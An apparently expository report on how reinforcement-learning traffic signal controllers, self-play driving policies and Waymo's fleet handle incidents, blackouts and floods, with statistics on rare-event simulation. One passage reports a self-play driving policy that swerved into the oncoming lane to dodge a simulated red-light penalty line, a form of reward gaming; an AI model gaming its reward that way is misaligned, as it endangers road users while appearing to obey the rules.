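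Random incidents also make it harder to judge whether a controller is learning stably. Nguyen and colleagues measure stability by the average squared change in travel time from one training episode to the next. For IDQN on the grid, this rises from 7 without incidents to 815 with them, equivalent to typical changes of about 3 and 29 seconds. They interpret the increase as unstable learning. However, max-pressure, which does not learn, had a spread in travel time of about 20 seconds across test episodes with incidents on the same grid. If that spread is a standard deviation, successive episodes would typically differ by about 28 seconds even without learning, so most of the variation in IDQN's travel time could come from the incidents themselves.

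FMA2C was judged the most robust method overall. It trained on 1,400 hours (58 days) of simulated traffic, while IDQN trained on about four days.

### Frozen policies in new incidents

In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues froze the policies of IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C and tested them in new episodes. They left out IPPO because it had overfitted to its training. They trained each of the three methods once with incidents and once without, so the tests show directly whether experience of incidents helps.

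In one study, policies trained without incidents often did better when incidents occurred. They were faster in eight of 15 comparisons across three methods and five networks. This nearly even split shows no consistent benefit from incident training, but it doesn't show that the training is generally harmful.

Some individual differences are large and point in opposite directions. In the Ingolstadt region, IDQN took 285 seconds after ordinary training and 453 after incident training. In the Cologne region, FMA2C took 292 seconds after ordinary training and 224 after incident training. Each figure averages 100 test episodes, so it measures the tested policy fairly well. But the tests appear to cover one selected policy from each kind of training, and repeating the training might produce a policy that ranks differently.

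Incident training could also make a controller worse on ordinary days. On the grid without incidents, IDQN took 152 seconds after ordinary training and 254 after incident training.

Nguyen and colleagues also measure how much travel time rises between training and testing. In the Ingolstadt corridor, it rose by 154% under IDQN trained without incidents and tested with them. Part of this increase comes from the blocked roads themselves, which slow traffic under any controller. Travel time in the same network rose by 70% under max-pressure, which requires no training.

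### Learning while incidents occur

The third experiment is closest to adaptation after deployment. On the grid and in the Ingolstadt region, Nguyen and colleagues trained each method without incidents, then introduced incidents and let it keep learning.

On the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 as it continued to learn. Random control, which ignores traffic, averaged 256 seconds on the same grid with incidents, so IDQN temporarily did worse than random control. In the second experiment, a frozen IDQN policy averaged 235 seconds under the same kind of incidents, which suggests that continued learning caused some of the increase. The comparison is rough because 400 is a peak and 235 is an average, and the two experiments may have used different trained policies.

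IDQN gradually recovered but stayed volatile. MPLight and FMA2C had smaller initial increases, of about 60 and 25 seconds, but both got worse as they continued to learn.

Results differed in the Ingolstadt region, where MPLight had failed to settle even before the incidents began and IDQN did not adapt to them. FMA2C had an early spike, then improved until it levelled off at about 303 seconds. Greedy control took 334 seconds, but fixed timing took 309 in the same network with incidents, so FMA2C was only about 2% better than fixed timing after weeks of simulated learning.

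### Why experience helped in one study and not in the other

Rodrigues and Azevedo concluded in 2019 that controllers need to be trained on disruptions. In 2025, they and two colleagues found that training on incidents does not improve a controller's performance during incidents unless the controller has some explicit information about the incident.

The difference probably comes mainly from what each study tested. In the 2019 study, the incident blocked the same stretch of the same approach during the same two hours of every episode, and the results came from the end of training. This shows that a controller can learn to handle a known disruption, such as planned roadworks or a monthly stadium concert. T-REX tests policies on incidents whose location, size and timing are new to them, which better represents a crash.

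Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure of incident training to overfitting. They say policies trained on incidents learned those particular incidents, while policies with ordinary training learned more general traffic patterns. This explanation fits the results in the Cologne corridor, where the incident-trained IDQN took 135 seconds in the training episodes they used for comparison and 260 seconds in new incidents.

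The way they selected policies could produce the same gap. For each method, they picked the policy with the lowest average travel time over ten consecutive training episodes. On ordinary days, episodes are much alike, so a low average indicates a good policy. When incidents are random, the average can also be low because the incidents were mild. Some of the training runs with incidents may therefore have produced better policies than the ones selected.

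The policies may also have had too little experience of incidents. At two per episode, IDQN and MPLight each encountered about 200 in training, or fewer than ten per junction in a network of 21 junctions. FMA2C trained for 14 times as long and encountered about 2,800. Incident training improved its results in four of the five networks, compared with two for IDQN and one for MPLight. But the Cologne corridor has only three junctions, so each had about 67 incidents nearby, and IDQN and MPLight still did better there without incident training. Besides training for longer, FMA2C has a hierarchy that may have helped it use the experience.

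The controllers may also have been unable to detect incidents. At a single junction where the blockage is always on the east approach, a long queue from the east is a fairly reliable sign of it. In a network with random incidents, ten stationary cars may be waiting for a green or may be stuck behind a blocked lane further on, in which case a green is wasted on them. IDQN observes each lane's stopped vehicles, waiting times and average speed, but has no input that reports a blockage. Rerouted drivers make incidents harder to detect because they change the traffic at junctions that have no incident nearby. As with the concert crowd, the controller would need an extra input, such as a feed of reported incidents, to distinguish a blocked queue from one waiting for a green. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a version with such an input.

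Both explanations could be true, and neither study separates them. Training a controller on random incidents at a single junction, then testing it on incidents held back from training, would show whether the road network or the randomness causes the difficulty. Until someone runs that experiment, the safest conclusion is that rehearsal helps with disruptions that recur in much the same form but is unproven for others.

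### Variety of demand in training

The evidence that varied training helps is better for changes in demand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single demand pattern and another on that pattern plus two more, then tested both on patterns that neither had been trained on.

Their controller is more realistic than most because it uses the eight-phase layout of American signal cabinets. Two rings of four phases run side by side, and one phase from each ring is green at any time. A barrier in the sequence makes both rings finish with one street before either serves the other. This leaves eight permitted pairs of phases, and the controller can choose only pairs that the current state of the signals allows. But the junction is hypothetical, with uncalibrated driver behaviour and no right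 turns.

Kwesiga and colleagues also used a stronger baseline than the 2019 study, an actuated controller optimised separately for each test pattern. On the familiar pattern A, both learned controllers still reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement.

The difference between two demand patterns is measured on a scale from 0, for identical patterns, to 1. The controller trained on one pattern still did well on pattern E, which differs from A by 0.22. On pattern D, which differs from A by 0.60, it caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The controller trained on three patterns beat actuated control for most movements on D, but did slightly worse for left turns from the north and south. These turns carried only 60 vehicles an hour each, so they added little to the total delay that the controller minimises.

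Kwesiga and colleagues describe this as strong robustness to highly dissimilar demand. However, pattern D differs from B by only 0.35, so the three-pattern controller had trained on demand much closer to the test than the single-pattern controller had. The result therefore shows the benefit of wider training coverage more than it shows that the controller can handle conditions far outside that coverage. Training on three patterns also took longer, with the reward levelling off after about 1,250 simulated hours, compared with 500 for the single pattern, but the broader controller was nearly as good on pattern A.

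Demand in the paper's tests stayed between roughly 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. According to the paper, when demand is well above capacity, learned and actuated control both behave much like fixed timing because most greens run to their maximum length. An evacuation would overload many junctions, so the choice between these controllers may matter little there.

### Trials on real roads

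Field trials could show how learned signal controllers respond to unscripted disruptions. But *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* notes that most field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport have involved automated vehicles rather than roadside equipment.

The Greater Manchester trials covered 15 junctions over four years, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire. By comparison, the transport authority's engineer said in Searles's interview that more than 1,000 of the area's junctions run on SCOOT and MOVA, two established adaptive systems. The company behind the trials, VivaCity, claims an average 23% cut in journey times through a junction.

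The advantage was smaller against a stronger competitor. In the Cambridge pilot, VivaCity reported that outside evaluators found only similar journey times when they compared its controller with a recently validated version of MOVA. The size of a claimed improvement, both on the road and in simulation, depends partly on how well engineers have tuned the alternative.

These published figures are averages over weeks, which one bad afternoon hardly changes, so they don't show how the signals handled a crash, a closure or a failed detector. The Manchester trials ran during the pandemic, but the unusually light traffic was an easy test for a signal. In the 2019 simulations, a 30% fall in demand reduced the learned controller's advantage to 3%.

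The closest real-world evidence on sudden disruption comes from learned controllers that set speed limits. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 of them on 17 miles of the I-24 motorway near Nashville. The system trained in a simulator and went live in March 2024. In six months it made about 35 million decisions on 28 million trips. Its delay in responding to non-recurrent congestion, which does not follow the daily pattern, was 75% shorter, and its warnings to drivers about slow traffic ahead were 14% more accurate.

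This is evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work during unscheduled events. Zhang and colleagues also report 26% fewer crashes relative to traffic, but they call the data preliminary. The task is easier than signal control in one important respect, because traffic approaching a queue should slow down whether a crash or the evening rush caused the queue, while a traffic signal may need to respond differently to each.

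### From incidents to disasters

There is little evidence on disasters. Rodrigues and Azevedo, Nguyen and colleagues, and Kwesiga and colleagues did not simulate blackouts, floods or evacuations. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) observe in *Virtual Traffic Police* that researchers usually develop and evaluate adaptive signal control, including learned control, on only one or a few types of incident.

Only one of the four test events, the concert crowd, has a direct counterpart in these studies. The closest test to a blackout simulated failed detectors, but the signals kept working and traffic arrived as usual.

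Nguyen and colleagues count severe weather among the causes of incidents, but T-REX represents every incident as stationary vehicles blocking one or more lanes. This only partly represents a flooded road, because drivers can't enter a blocked lane but can drive into water. Travel time, the main measure in these experiments, would not show the danger until cars began to stall.

For an evacuation with reversed lanes, even the concert results offer little guidance, because that surge left the layout of the junction unchanged.

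In an emergency, the alternative to a learned controller may be a police officer. Wei and colleagues say the usual response to an incident is to send an officer to take over the signal, which they call slow and labour-intensive. But an officer can see water on the road or a blocked lane that the detectors miss. The experiments above compare learned control with other automatic controllers, so they don't show whether a city should keep a learned policy running once an officer has arrived.

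## How autonomous vehicles perform in unfamiliar events

An unfamiliar event can make a traffic signal waste green time, and it can make a driverless car crash or stop and block the road. Researchers have used simulators to train driving policies purely by reinforcement learning and test them on scenes left out of training. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has run driverless cars through a real blackout and real floods.

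### Self-play at large scale

In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple for self-play. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, and one neural network controls all of them. The eight maps contain 136 km of road, which the simulator randomly stretches, skews and mirrors.

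Each road user earns reward for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for running red lights or accelerating sharply. Gigaflow gives every road user different weights for these terms, so some drive cautiously and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. Each road user observes only its own weights, so the policy has to work even though other drivers' intentions are hidden. Training used no human driving data or scripted scenarios. It covered 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

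The team then froze the policy and ran it on three benchmarks that other groups had built. It scored 94.7 out of 100 on CARLA, 93.8 on nuPlan and 99.16 on Waymax, and beat the best specialised system on each. nuPlan and Waymax recreate recorded traffic from real roads. In 44,097 Waymax scenes the policy had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. They blamed nearly all the others on simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car or on scenes that began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. The team published videos of the incidents, but nobody independent made that judgement.

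These tests changed the roads, the behaviour of other drivers and the errors in the sensor data, but the driving stayed fairly ordinary. The CARLA roads were not new, though, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's own. The team also staged two road closures. In one, an obstruction reduced several motorway lanes to one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane still merged unreliably, but all of them got through after 90 million km, which is more trial and error than any company could collect on public roads.

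The paper's best-known figure is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. For that test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every road user, all controlled by the same policy, to put safety first. For comparison, they cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, who share the road with people who drive differently from them.

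### What went wrong in an attempt to repeat it

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the Gigaflow self-play recipe and trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they aimed to eventually drive a real car. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the policies scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93.

This doesn't refute the Apple result, because the Tartu networks were a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with Apple's 9,500. The Tartu researchers also changed the maps and parts of the design. But they watched recordings of the failures, so their paper is more informative than most about what caused them.

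Some failures came from the way the simulator represented traffic rules. It drew a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had swung into the oncoming lane to drive round the line, which avoided the penalty but would be dangerous on a street. Most of the other violations occurred because the simulators differed on when a car has run a light.

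The policy had also learned to negotiate with other cars more than to obey signs. In 63 constructed scenes, two cars approached a junction where one should have given way. They never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the give-way lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. Negotiation works if the other car runs the same policy, but in CARLA the other cars follow fixed rules. There, a car driven by the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both then braked and neither moved again.

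The range of conditions a policy meets in training depends heavily on what its designers decide to vary, as the Tartu training set-up shows. Half of its episodes had every traffic light switched off, so the policy routinely drove through junctions without working signals. The friction between tyres and road varied from 0.7 to 1.3, so the policy never drove on anything more slippery than 0.7. Policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless training also varied how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration.

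### How far performance falls

Other studies measure the drop more directly. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 10,000 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. In 10,000 new scenes of the same kind, 99.8% of cars reached their goals. They then took 13 scenes that the policy handled perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars, so each car had to turn round. The share reaching their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fewer than 2% of cars in the recorded data had made a U-turn or reversed, and most of those reversing were only leaving a parking space.

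About 10% of the cars collided and 7% left the road, but most of the failures were the 42% that did neither and never arrived. Another 15 minutes of training on the 13 scenes brought the success rate back to 100% on those same scenes, but this doesn't show that the policy had learned to turn round anywhere else.

Training on more roads helps up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained on different numbers of maps. The policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests. The rate fell to 28.9% with 100 maps and 5.8% with 1,000, then levelled off at 3% to 4% with 10,000 or 50,000. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three methods trained in a single CARLA town. In four other towns, the best of them completed 14.3% of its drives on average. The paper's proposed method completed 5.8%, though its collisions happened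 at about half the speed of the others'.

Adding maps to a simulator provides new road layouts but no new kinds of event, so designers have to add those events themselves. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) added construction cones, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who step out between cars. Its self-play policy scored 94.19 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 70.87 on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare situations such as accident sites and roadworks. The score of PDM-Closed, a leading hand-written planner, fell much further, from 92.13 to 42.

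That is good evidence for practising rare events in simulation, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, because the InterPlan hazards resemble those in the training. Wu and colleagues, who work at Applied Intuition, the company that developed the policy, point out this resemblance. On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route. Much like the cars with goals behind them, it mostly stayed safe but often failed to get through.

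Learned driving models that work from cameras and other sensors can fail more severely. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven models of different kinds, so its results are not specific to reinforcement learning. Each unfamiliar route was paired with a familiar one at the same place with the same traffic, and success rates were 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. Success rates fell most in scenes that required unusual behaviour, such as stopping and waiting because lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road.

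Better sensing would have prevented only some of these crashes. One model, SimLingo, drove at a wall printed with a picture of a road because it mistook the picture for the road ahead. Another, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking its path but still planned to continue at full speed. The planner that received the exact position of every object had all the information it needed but had not learned how to respond to blocked roads. Its combined benchmark score fell by nearly 70% on those roads, the largest drop of all.

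### The San Francisco blackout

The events below show what happens to a driverless fleet when a city stops working normally. Waymo does not specify in its accounts of its failures which component made each decision, so these events are evidence about whole systems and not a test of reinforcement learning.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without electricity at one point and that cars stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo explained the event three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

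Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice before it moves. The company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many cars met them at once that requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic by hand.

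In a second Fortune report (2025), a resident said that five Waymo cars had crowded the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that staff may then need to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. When officials asked residents to keep off the roads, Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

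The designers had foreseen a single car facing a single dark signal and written a rule for it, but the fleet as a whole was in an unfamiliar situation. In an invented example, 600 cars share ten operators, each of whom can answer one request a minute. If each car asks for help once in every 100 minutes of driving on a normal day, the operators receive about six requests a minute, and cars hardly wait.

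In a blackout, each car asks once in every 20 minutes of driving. If all 600 kept moving, they would make 30 requests a minute, and the operators can answer ten. A waiting car makes no further requests, so the number of moving cars falls until they generate only ten a minute:

moving cars = 10 requests a minute × 20 minutes between requests = 200

Of the 600 cars in the fleet, 400 are standing still, and the average wait is 400/10 = 40 minutes. The fleet would get most of the way to this state within an hour. The stopped cars are now obstacles, even though no individual car has become much worse at driving. Each extra operator would free only 20 cars, so keeping the fleet moving would take about 30 operators.

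To reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff, Waymo began giving them information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This resembles the event-night flag that would help a signal controller distinguish a concert from an ordinary evening. The change also removes some human checks. Waymo's post does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or how often staff had corrected a car's choice, and outsiders would need that last figure to judge how useful the checks were.

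### Floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

The April 2026 flood in San Antonio closely resembles the flooded-road test case. The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain on 20 April (KSAT, *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road*, 2026), and two flash-flood warnings were in force that day (FOX Weather, *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*). An empty Waymo car drove into the water, and the current carried it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later (WDBO radio).

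Waymo's filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and "proceeded at reduced speed". This was the wrong response, because slowing down is sensible in a shallow puddle but does little good in a current that can lift a car.

Suppose a car gives probability p to the water being impassable. If L is the loss from driving into such water and B is the cost of blocking the lane, it should stop whenever

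p L > B

If L is a thousand times B, the car should stop whenever the chance is above 0.1%. This rule rarely matters on a dry day, but during a storm it would stop cars at water all over the city. B would then rise, because the stopped cars might block lanes that ambulances needed.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather rules and map changes. On 24 April, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing lists a submission date of 6 May, but the regulator's reply of 11 May dates the company's report to 1 May. In that reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treated the restrictions as an interim remedy, noted that the permanent one was still in development, and required an amended report describing it.

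The interim remedy narrowed the operating domain without improving the cars' ability to judge water, and it depended on anticipating where floods would occur. On 20 May, a month after the restrictions took effect, a journalist in Atlanta rode in a Waymo car that drove through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) also describes a car stalled in Atlanta with water near its headlights. Waymo paused service in six southern cities and promised further software safeguards. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still reported only that the company had said it was working on those safeguards.

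### Construction zones and the November storms

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because a software fault could let them enter closed construction zones on motorways, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). On 17 November, California barred the company's cars from its motorways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then withdrew from motorways in every state.

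Heavy rain flooded San Francisco the next day. Waymo had reduced its fleet after seeing the forecast, but the mayor counted at least five of its cars stranded on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One of them blocked the lane with the shallowest water, which other drivers needed. A passenger at another junction waited half an hour before remote staff, who had failed at first, moved her car into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another car disabled in floodwater on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m., after the streets had flooded.

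The car in San Antonio kept driving when it should have stopped, whereas several cars in San Francisco stopped and got in the way. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the San Francisco cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. Waymo may have made its cars more cautious after the spring, but the recall concerned faster roads, and the cars may always have stopped for water on city streets.

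When more storms approached on 23 November, Waymo worked around the weakness in its driving system by pausing the service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather. A taxi company can easily pause because its passengers can travel another way, but a pause is harder for anyone who relies on driverless cars during an evacuation.

### Three different failures

These events have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

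| Event | Did the cars recognise it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Yes, they treated dark signals as four-way stops | Too many cars asked the same staff for help |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Yes, the car detected the water | It slowed down and drove in |
| Atlanta floods, May 2026 | Unclear | Cars entered water despite new restrictions |
| Motorway construction zones, 2026 | Unclear | Cars entered, or could enter, closed areas |
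| San Francisco floods, November 2026 | Probably, since several stopped | Stopped cars blocked traffic, and staff struggled to move at least one |

A car that fails to recognise an event needs better sensors, wider training or a warning from outside. SimLingo clearly failed in this way when it hit the painted wall, and the cars in the construction-zone incidents may have too. The San Antonio car had already detected the water, so a warning would have helped little. It needed a different rule for what to do next. A developer can usually test such a rule in simulation, provided that the simulated water behaves like real water.

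Testing one car at a time doesn't show whether the staff who help the whole fleet will be overloaded. A developer could put a car through thousands of dark junctions, find that it asks for help at a few and gets a prompt answer each time, and reasonably call the design safe. But staff may be unable to keep up when the whole fleet needs help in the same hour. Retraining may reduce the number of requests, but the company still needs enough staff for the busiest hour, or cars that can get through a junction without help.

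The same applies to traffic signals. If a city's learned controllers all hand over to human operators in unfamiliar conditions, a citywide blackout will trigger every handover at once. Stopping a car is also a fallback, and it causes little trouble where other traffic can get around, as on a quiet street. But forty cars stopped on the main roads out of a flooded district could trap people.

### Good averages and bad days

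Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of driverless operation and "a record of improving road safety". A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo's cars caused no injuries. That finding doesn't include a rate per mile, so it can't show whether the cars crash less often than human drivers. Even if Waymo's claim is entirely right, it doesn't contradict anything described above.

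Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in all conditions. A driverless fleet has 0.2 on ordinary days and 10 during rare events, which make up 0.5% of its miles. Its average is

0.995 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 10 ≈ 0.25

The fleet has 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but ten times as many during the rare events. A city deciding whether to let the cars run during a hurricane needs the rare-event figure.

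Average crash rates omit some harms completely. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for half an hour without crashing adds nothing to the crash rate, even if an ambulance is behind it. When Waymo takes its cars off the road before a storm, it prevents accidents but also removes the most difficult miles from its record, while the record for human drivers still includes the miles they drive in the storm.

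How safe an autonomous vehicle appears also depends on which human crash rate it is compared with. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a national average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, alongside a rate of up to one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. The San Francisco rate is about 33 times higher, partly because city driving is harder and perhaps because it includes minor crashes that are never reported to the police.

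A large mileage is also weak evidence of how autonomous vehicles handle events that happen once every few years. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in December 2025, all during one power cut in one city on one day. Those crossings are good evidence that a car can usually get across a dark junction, but they provide only one observation of how a fleet copes with a citywide blackout. Waymo had to pause the service during that blackout.

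## Whether simulated training covers rare disasters

Waymo can take its cars off the road before a storm, but a city has to keep its signals running, and a driverless car in an evacuation has to keep driving. Their controllers need to be trained for such events beforehand, and the obvious place to do that is a simulator, where training for a flood puts nobody at risk.

Simulated training covers a disaster only if the simulator produces the event often enough for the policy to learn from it and simulates its consequences realistically. The policy must then learn a good response that also works on a real road. A developer who has simulated a thousand floods has shown, at most, that the simulator can produce floods often enough for the policy to learn from them.

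### Events that a simulator cannot produce

SUMO, the simulator in which Alsaqabi trained a signal controller, has practically no crashes. Al Rafi and colleagues explain that simulated cars about to collide at a junction make an emergency stop instead. The researchers therefore measure danger by counting near misses, in which a car would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. Their count leaves out near misses between cars that cross or merge.

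During a blackout, real drivers at a dark junction negotiate priority, and some of them misjudge it. In SUMO, a misjudgement delays traffic by a few seconds, so a policy that sends heavy traffic from a working junction towards a dark one is penalised for the delay but never for a crash, however long it trains.

Other events are missing from simulations because nobody has programmed them yet. Al Rafi and colleagues leave lane closures and pedestrians to future versions of their benchmark. An evacuation with reversed lanes would need a new map and new signal phases. Programmers can add all of these, but they can't add events that nobody has thought of.

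### How often a rare event appears

Suppose a simulator can produce a flood and does so in one episode out of 10,000, on average. Nguyen and colleagues' longest training run on incidents lasted 1,400 one-hour episodes. The chance that at least one flood appears in that many is

1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

so the policy would probably finish its training without meeting a flood. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 episodes, and even those contain only three floods on average. Very large simulations do much better. Gigaflow's 9,500 years of driving would include about 8,300 occurrences of something that happens once in 10,000 hours, provided that the simulator can produce it.

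Measuring how often a policy fails can take far more runs. The plain method is to run N simulations and count the failures. As O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) show in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, the relative error of the result is about √((1 − p)/(N p)), where p is the true probability of failure. For a small p and a relative error of ε, this gives

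N ≈ 1/(p ε²)

If the probability of failure per run, p, is one in a million and the developer wants to estimate it to within about 10%, the number of runs needed, N, is 1/(0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million. These runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance.

Often a developer sees no failures and wants to know what that proves. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make such a record only 5% likely:

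(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After three thousand runs without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need

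3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was at least as safe. For comparison, Waymo put its total at nearly 200 million miles in February 2026.

Even 275 million miles driven without a death would show little about safety in disasters. If one mile in 10,000 were driven in a severe storm, the record would include 27,500 storm miles. By the rule of three, this would only exclude a rate in storms above one death every 9,200 miles. The true uncertainty would be larger, because those miles would come from a few storms and would not be independent.

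### The curse of rarity

Even a policy that encounters rare events in training may learn little from them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that as the events that matter become rarer, the useful part of the training signal is lost in noise.

A neural network learns through many small corrections. After each batch of experience, the training program averages the corrections that the individual experiences suggest. Liu and Feng consider the case where corrections from ordinary traffic cancel out on average and contribute nothing to safety. Individually they are not zero, so they add noise. If ρ is the share of experiences that are safety-critical, Liu and Feng prove that

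variance using all experiences ≥ (variance using critical experiences only)/ρ

When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, and the developer needs at least a million times as many samples for an equally precise correction. The proof assumes that the size of a correction doesn't depend on whether the experience was critical. Liu and Feng consider this plausible early in training, when the network is still close to random. Later, ordinary traffic should produce smaller corrections to a policy that already handles it, so the developer may need fewer extra samples.

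The natural remedy is to train only on the critical experiences, but this requires deciding which experiences are critical. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy must also learn from near misses in which it did the right thing. Much of the driving before a crash is ordinary, and the policy learns nothing about safety from it. In a flood, the critical moment may be when the car reaches the water, or two junctions earlier, when it could still have taken another road.

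### Making rare events common

Importance sampling produces rare events more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the result for having done so. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give the standard formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

estimate = (1/n) Σ L(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with L(x) = p(x)/q(x)

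Here xᵢ is one simulated run, and F is 1 if the policy failed in it and 0 if it didn't. The run has probability p(x) in the normal simulator and q(x) in the altered one, so a run that the developer made more common gets a smaller weight.

Suppose floods normally occur in one run out of 10,000 and the developer raises this to one in two. To correct for this, the developer gives each flooded run a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs include 500 with floods, and the policy fails in 20 of those and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.0002/1,000, or four in a million. Simulation at the normal flood rate would need about five million runs to collect 20 failures.

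That example is easy because the developer already knows that floods are the problem. O'Kelly and colleagues used a method that searches for dangerous conditions by running a batch of simulations, picking out the most dangerous 1%, shifting the simulator's settings towards those, and repeating. They tested it on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California with six cars. One car ran the driving policy under test, and the other five ran a model that imitated recorded human drivers. The search shifted the settings to box in the tested car and speed up the cars behind it by 20%, and it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

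Altering the simulator generally improved accuracy more for rarer events, and did not improve it for the most common ones tested. For a policy that used laser sensors, 100,000 runs of either simulator gave the most dangerous kind of event a probability of 20 in a million, with a margin of error of 14 in a million for the plain simulator and 9 for the altered one. The plain simulator would have needed about 250,000 runs to match that precision, fewer than the 500,000 used to learn the altered settings. The method did better for a policy that drove from camera images, where learning took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 runs each, the margin of error was 18 in a million for the altered simulator and 46 for the plain one.

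Arief and colleagues warn that importance sampling can badly underestimate a risk without any sign of the error. In the flood example, suppose the policy also fails when a burst water main floods a street on a dry day, which happens in six runs out of a million. The 500 dry runs will almost certainly include no such failure. The estimate then stays at four in a million when the true figure is ten, and the calculated margin of error does not reflect the missed failures.

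Their own method aims for an upper limit on the probability of dangerous conditions instead of a single estimate. A neural network learns a region that encloses all of them, and the method calculates the probability of the whole region. If the network is poor, the limit is too high but still valid. This guarantee requires, roughly, that making any one condition worse never turns a failure into a success. Traffic may not meet this requirement, because a heavier jam slows everyone down and can prevent a crash.

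Large events are also harder to sample than small ones. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most tests that use it cover short scenes with few road users. An evacuation involves thousands of drivers over several hours, and no study described here has applied importance sampling at that scale.

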